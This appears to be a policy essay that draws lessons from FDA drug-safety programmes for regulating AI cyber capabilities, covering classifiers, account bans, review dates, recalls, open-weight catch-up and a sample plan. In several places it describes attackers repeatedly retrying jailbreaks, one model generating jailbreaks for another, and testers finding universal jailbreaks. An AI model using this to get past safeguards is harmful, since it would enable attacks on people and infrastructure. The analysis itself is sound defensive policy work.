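The FDA can keep a drug off the market, and the AI Now Institute identifies this power as the main source of the agency's influence over companies. No regulator has an equivalent general power over AI, so requiring mitigations to ship with new capabilities would need a law to create one.

Such a gate might influence AI developers even more than it does drug companies. Carpenter and Ezell observe that drug companies profit more from new products than old ones, so even a successful company wants to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. OpenAI released three major models within about five months in 2026. A developer with that schedule would need the regulator's approval several times a year, so it would have good reason not to mislead the regulator.

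The checks after approval are weaker for AI than for drugs. A doctor, a pharmacist or an insurer can refuse to supply or pay for a drug, and none of them works for the manufacturer. The AI Now Institute describes them as a second line of defence when the FDA has not been strict enough. An AI developer often sells directly to the user and screens requests with its own classifier. Cloud companies and websites that host models could act as independent checks, and the Ada Lovelace Institute wants these hosts to remove dangerous models or report them to regulators. But Google, Amazon and Microsoft dominate cloud computing and also develop their own models.

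A company would find it hard to develop a drug in secret, because it needs patients, hospitals and the FDA's permission to run trials. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators could notice it, as Carpenter and Ezell suggest. Adapting an existing model takes far less, so the regulator would probably learn of many adaptations only after someone had used them.

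### Attackers who keep trying

AI safeguards have to withstand people who set out to break them, whereas a pharmacist who checks a clozapine patient's white blood cell count has no opponent. People do sometimes cheat drug programmes, as the sellers of the fentanyl spray Subsys did.

Two calculations with invented numbers show why this is difficult. Suppose customers use a model in a million sessions, 100 of them malicious, and a classifier catches 99% of the malicious sessions but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

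| | Total | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious sessions | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless sessions | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

One attack gets through, and the classifier blocks 9,999 harmless sessions. Only 99 of its 10,098 blocks, about 1%, are correct. The share is this low because attackers are so rare, even though the classifier is quite accurate. If the developer reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, about 9% of blocks would be correct.

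Drug screening also produces false positives. Most clozapine patients with a mildly low white cell count never developed the severe condition, but a doctor could repeat the test and watch the trend. An AI developer can similarly send flagged sessions to a slower, more accurate check before deciding what to do about the customer.

In the second calculation, an attacker makes 100 attempts to get past the classifier, each with an independent 1% chance of success. The chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even though the classifier stops 99% of attempts.

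Account bans can change this by limiting the number of attempts. An attacker needs 69 accounts for an even chance of success if the developer closes each account after one blocked attempt, and 23 if it closes each after three. Opening that many accounts is easy with throwaway email addresses but much harder if every account requires a verified identity.

Banning people after a single flag would also shut out many harmless customers. At the same invented error rate, a harmless customer who uses the model ten times has about a 10% chance of being flagged at least once, but only about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being flagged three or more times, so waiting for three flags looks sensible.

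But real attempts are not independent, which can make bans too harsh or too weak. A security engineer may trigger the classifier every day for legitimate reasons. An attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can keep using it, and a ban triggered by blocked attempts won't stop someone whose attempts succeed. Attackers could also develop an attack on a downloaded model, where nobody can ban them, before trying it on a hosted one. Carpenter cites 2023 research in which one language model wrote jailbreaks for another, often in fewer than 20 tries, and some of these also worked on other models. The developer therefore also has to search the sessions it allowed for signs of misuse.

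### Harm to people who never used the product

The person who takes a drug usually bears most of its risk, although thalidomide harmed children whose mothers took it. So patients have a reason to read the warnings and attend the blood tests. A ransomware gang using AI has no similar reason to follow safeguards, because the harm falls on its victims.

Warnings and signed forms are therefore much less useful against AI misuse. They may help a customer who could cause harm by accident, but a criminal can ignore the warning and sign the form. The AI Now Institute makes a related point about ordinary commercial uses, where an employer may choose an AI system and benefit from it, while the applicants the system rejects don't know it exists and can't opt out.

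Deciding how much risk is acceptable is also harder for AI. When the FDA approves a cancer drug, the patients who benefit are mostly the ones who face the side effects. An AI regulator would be letting a company's customers benefit from a model at some risk to hospitals, power companies and others who never agreed to it. This is a good reason for a public body to set the safety standard, since neither the developer nor its customers would suffer most of the harm if it were too low.

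### Measuring the effect

AI's biggest advantage over drugs is that the effects of mitigations are easier to measure. The FDA spent years asking opioid manufacturers for data linking prescriber training to prescribing. The developer of a hosted model can record every session and run a new classifier on last month's requests to see what would have changed. It can also switch the classifier on for a random half of accounts and compare the two groups. FDA staff once suggested a randomised study of opioid prescriber training, but that would have taken far longer to organise.

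But these measurements mostly count blocked requests, while the public cares about attacks. Carpenter compares the problem to medicine's use of surrogate endpoints, early signs such as a shrinking tumour. The jailbreak success rate might serve as a surrogate for harm. Surrogates can be misleading, though, and about a fifth of the cancer uses that won accelerated approval later lost it. A safeguard could stop thousands of casual users while a few skilled attackers did as much damage as before. The regulator should therefore check the surrogate against real incidents whenever they occur.

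The regulator also has to see the evidence. Carpenter and Ezell describe several ways it could be misled:

- The developer shows it only some of the tests.
- The tests miss the dangerous behaviour.
- Someone modifies the model after the regulator has examined it.
- The regulator never learns that the model or its developer exists.

The first problem is less serious with drugs because companies register them with the FDA before testing them on people, and outside doctors and statisticians take part in the trials. An AI developer can run ten tests in private and publish only the best result. A pairing requirement could make developers register each test and its pass mark before running it. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes something similar, based on how the United States certifies aircraft. While the model is still in training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the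 developer would plan experiments to show that the model met each one.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list or design a reliable experiment for every item. A requirement limited to cyberattacks would need a much shorter list. It would also avoid a weakness of many European drug studies, which had no pass mark, so their authors could decide afterwards what counted as success.

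Attacking a model to find its weaknesses resembles a bank stress test more than a drug trial, because the testers look for the worst case instead of an average result. But bank regulators have much more data and staff. According to Carpenter and Ezell, they see hundreds or even thousands of indicators from each bank every quarter, and US agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. Carpenter knew of no financial regulator that made a stress test a condition of releasing a product, so doing this for AI would be fairly new.

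### Review dates

The FDA's standard review schedule is far too slow for AI. A company must make its first assessment of a drug safety programme after 18 months, by which time an AI developer may have replaced its model several times. AI reviews would have to come after days or weeks, and a new jailbreak or a serious attack should trigger an extra one.

Setting a deadline is much easier than making a company meet it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 follow-up commitments five years later. Carpenter also cites a study of drugs approved from 2013 to 2016, which found that more than seven in ten follow-up studies were late by the end of 2020. These delays strengthen the case for making permission to sell expire automatically.

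The rule may need a review date too. Carpenter suggests, as a question for research, that AI rules could be easier to reverse than drug rules because companies and professions have not spent decades organising themselves around them. That possibility supports starting with a limited rule and revising it. American drug law also developed in stages. A 1906 law let the government act against drugs already on sale, a 1938 law required proof of safety before sale, and a 1962 law added a requirement to prove that the drug worked. Copying this slow approach is risky because an AI disaster might do damage that no later rule could repair.

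### Taking a model back

The 1938 law followed a disaster with a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a chemical used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that the manufacturer had checked the medicine's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not whether it was poisonous. In 1937 the FDA sent nearly all of its inspectors and chemists to recover the shipments. By the time they had retrieved 234 gallons, more than 100 people had died.

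A hosted AI model is far easier to recall than a drug, because no drug company can change the pills already in people's homes. Anthropic shut down Fable 5 for everyone on the day it received the government's order, and later restored it with a new classifier for every user. So a withdrawal rule could work better for hosted models than for drugs, although businesses that depend on the model would object, just as patients do when a drug is withdrawn.

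Open-weight models cannot be withdrawn, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. Their safeguards may also offer little protection. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, refused none of the offensive cyber or risky biology tasks that the safety organisation SaferAI set it.

An open-weight developer would therefore have to provide all its proof before release and test the model with its safeguards removed. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that this standard may be prohibitively high. They want CAISI to develop tests for open models now, because otherwise frightened officials may ban the models.

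Theft can turn a closed model into an open one. Carpenter notes that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf, and nobody is likely to take it and use it for something else. An AI model that its developer decides not to release can still be stolen, or can cause harm during testing, as an OpenAI model did in July. The drug model offers little guidance on these risks, and a pairing requirement would need security rules that apply during development.

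### How soon do open models catch up?

An AI regulator that refuses to approve a model has to expect that a foreign company may release the weights of a similar one around six months later. When the FDA rejects a drug, it doesn't expect a foreign company to publish instructions for making an equivalent. Several researchers have estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

The research group Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models on a combined measure of general ability, while Britain's AISI looked at cyber abilities. The post *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

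| Estimate | What it compares | Open models behind by |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities on different dates. The larger gap on private benchmarks also suggests public ones can make open models look better than they are. For a rule about cyberattacks, AISI's estimate is the most relevant. It is shorter than the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025, so defenders may be losing time.

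Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from this trend that there is little point in arguing over access to one closed model. He is right that a restriction on one company can't keep the capability away from attackers for long, but his conclusion goes too far. A restriction can delay criminals by several months, and The Decoder reports AISI's concern that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare, so the delay has some value.

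Other countries might adopt similar rules. European drug regulation was once less strict than American, but Carpenter points out that Europe moved towards the American approach, and many observers now consider its rules stricter. Many people had expected countries to compete by lowering their standards. This is encouraging, but the change took decades, and an AI rule also has to work during the next few months.

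### Using the time before everyone has it

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, society knows what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner thinks governments should focus on using the buffer well instead of trying to keep dangerous models away from criminals forever.

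Training the best model in the world keeps getting more expensive, but reproducing any fixed level of ability gets cheaper, and the argument depends on both trends. A capability that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a powerful laptop in a couple of years. A government can keep watching the few companies at the frontier, but to restrict one fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, it has to watch more and more people.

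Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could guard the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Bernardi and colleagues similarly conclude that governments should pair restrictions on AI with adaptation elsewhere in society, because AI capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company offered to match its performance for a tenth of that. Adaptation can take several forms. For example, if criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into revealing passwords, a company can help avoid the attack by making staff contact details harder to find.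 It can also defend itself by training staff and limiting who can open sensitive files, and reduce the damage by planting false documents among the real ones.

For attacks on power grids and other infrastructure, the measures they list include better detection of intruders, spare equipment and plans for rapid repairs. These work whichever model the attacker used, even one from a developer that ignores every rule. They also let society accept more open-weight models and gain their benefits. But most of this work falls to thousands of organisations that an AI regulator doesn't control, and many will put it off.

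To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggests that developers delay wide release and that researchers get better at predicting dangerous abilities, so that preparation starts earlier. Early warning matters most in biology. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks may have been enough for software companies to patch the flaws that Mythos found, but vaccines, protective equipment and disease monitoring take much longer to prepare. If those preparations begin only when a dangerous model is ready for sale, a short delay will achieve very little.

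A few weeks was probably optimistic even for software. Almost seven months after Project Glasswing began, developers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. By AISI's estimate, an open model could have caught up in that time. Patches can also help attackers. A report from October 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, found that GLM-5.3 had worked out flaws in Firefox from published security fixes and built working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. A flaw remains dangerous until people install the update, so a regulator should measure installations as well as patches.

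Toner acknowledges that the strategy may fail if AI advances too quickly, if several dangers arrive at once, or if someone finds a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. It also isn't meant to address the danger of AI systems escaping human control. For misuse, though, it gives a pairing requirement the realistic aim of keeping attackers out while defenders fix as much as they can.

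### A sample plan

The plan below is for an imaginary hosted model that can find unknown flaws in well-defended software and write exploits for them. All the numbers in the plan are invented. The plan would apply from the first large internal test, and each line is based on something that worked or failed with drugs.

| Part of the plan | What the developer and regulator must do | Drug lesson |
|---|---|---|
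| Risk | Name one danger: someone outside the approved group uses the model to write an exploit for an unpatched flaw. | The programme for the injection Zyprexa Relprevv named a specific reaction and when it occurs, so clinics knew what to watch for. |
| Safeguard | Check every request before answering it. Give full access only to verified security teams, and suspend an account after three confirmed violations. | Pharmacists saw a clozapine patient's blood count before supplying the drug. Bosentan's programme took people's word for it, and many tests were missing. |
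| Baseline | Before release, measure what novices and experts can do with existing tools, with the unprotected model and with the protected one. | Opioid manufacturers tested doctors only after training, so nobody knew what the training had changed. |
| Outside test | The regulator chooses the testers and sends the developer the bill. The model passes if experts need at least 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak. | Surveys by fentanyl manufacturers looked good, while insurance claims revealed dangerous prescribing. |
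| Reporting dates | The developer reports after 7 days, after 30 days and then monthly, and reports any universal jailbreak within 72 hours. The regulator replies within 14 days. | The FDA took 7 to 11 months to answer reports on rapid-acting fentanyl. |
| Trigger for withdrawal | Stop public access within 24 hours if a jailbreak gives ordinary users abilities well above the baseline and the developer can't block it. Approved defenders keep their access. | Europe suspended hydroxyethyl starch nine years after first restricting it, although doctors had kept giving it to the wrong patients. |
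| Date of expiry | Permission ends after 180 days unless the developer shows that the safeguard still works. The regulator must also justify keeping each restriction. | Sarepta missed its deadline for proving that Exondys 51 works and kept selling it. Clozapine's programme lasted 35 years, probably longer than necessary. |

The 40-hour pass mark is the most debatable number. By December 2025, British testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, so a rule that required a perfect safeguard would block them all. But they broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in about six hours, so a 40-hour mark would have delayed that model's public release until OpenAI improved its safeguards. The regulator should base the number on how quickly the developer can detect and stop an attacker. A safeguard that lasts 40 hours is much more useful if the developer notices the attack on the first day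 than if noticing it takes a week.

The 180-day limit roughly matches the time open models take to catch up in cybersecurity. By then, an attacker may be able to download a similar model, and blocking the hosted one may mainly inconvenience honest customers. The regulator should decide this from new measurements, because if the baseline changed automatically whenever a rival released an unprotected model, one careless company could loosen the rules for everyone.

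The plan also needs money for fixes. The developer could give approved defenders access 60 days before the public and pay overstretched volunteers to fix the flaws the defenders find. Its monthly report would include the share of users who had installed each fix.

An open-weight developer could complete the lines on risk, baseline and outside testing, but not the ones on account suspension or withdrawal. Under the plan, it could not publish the weights until it showed either that the unprotected model adds little to what attackers can already do or that defenders had installed enough of the fixes.
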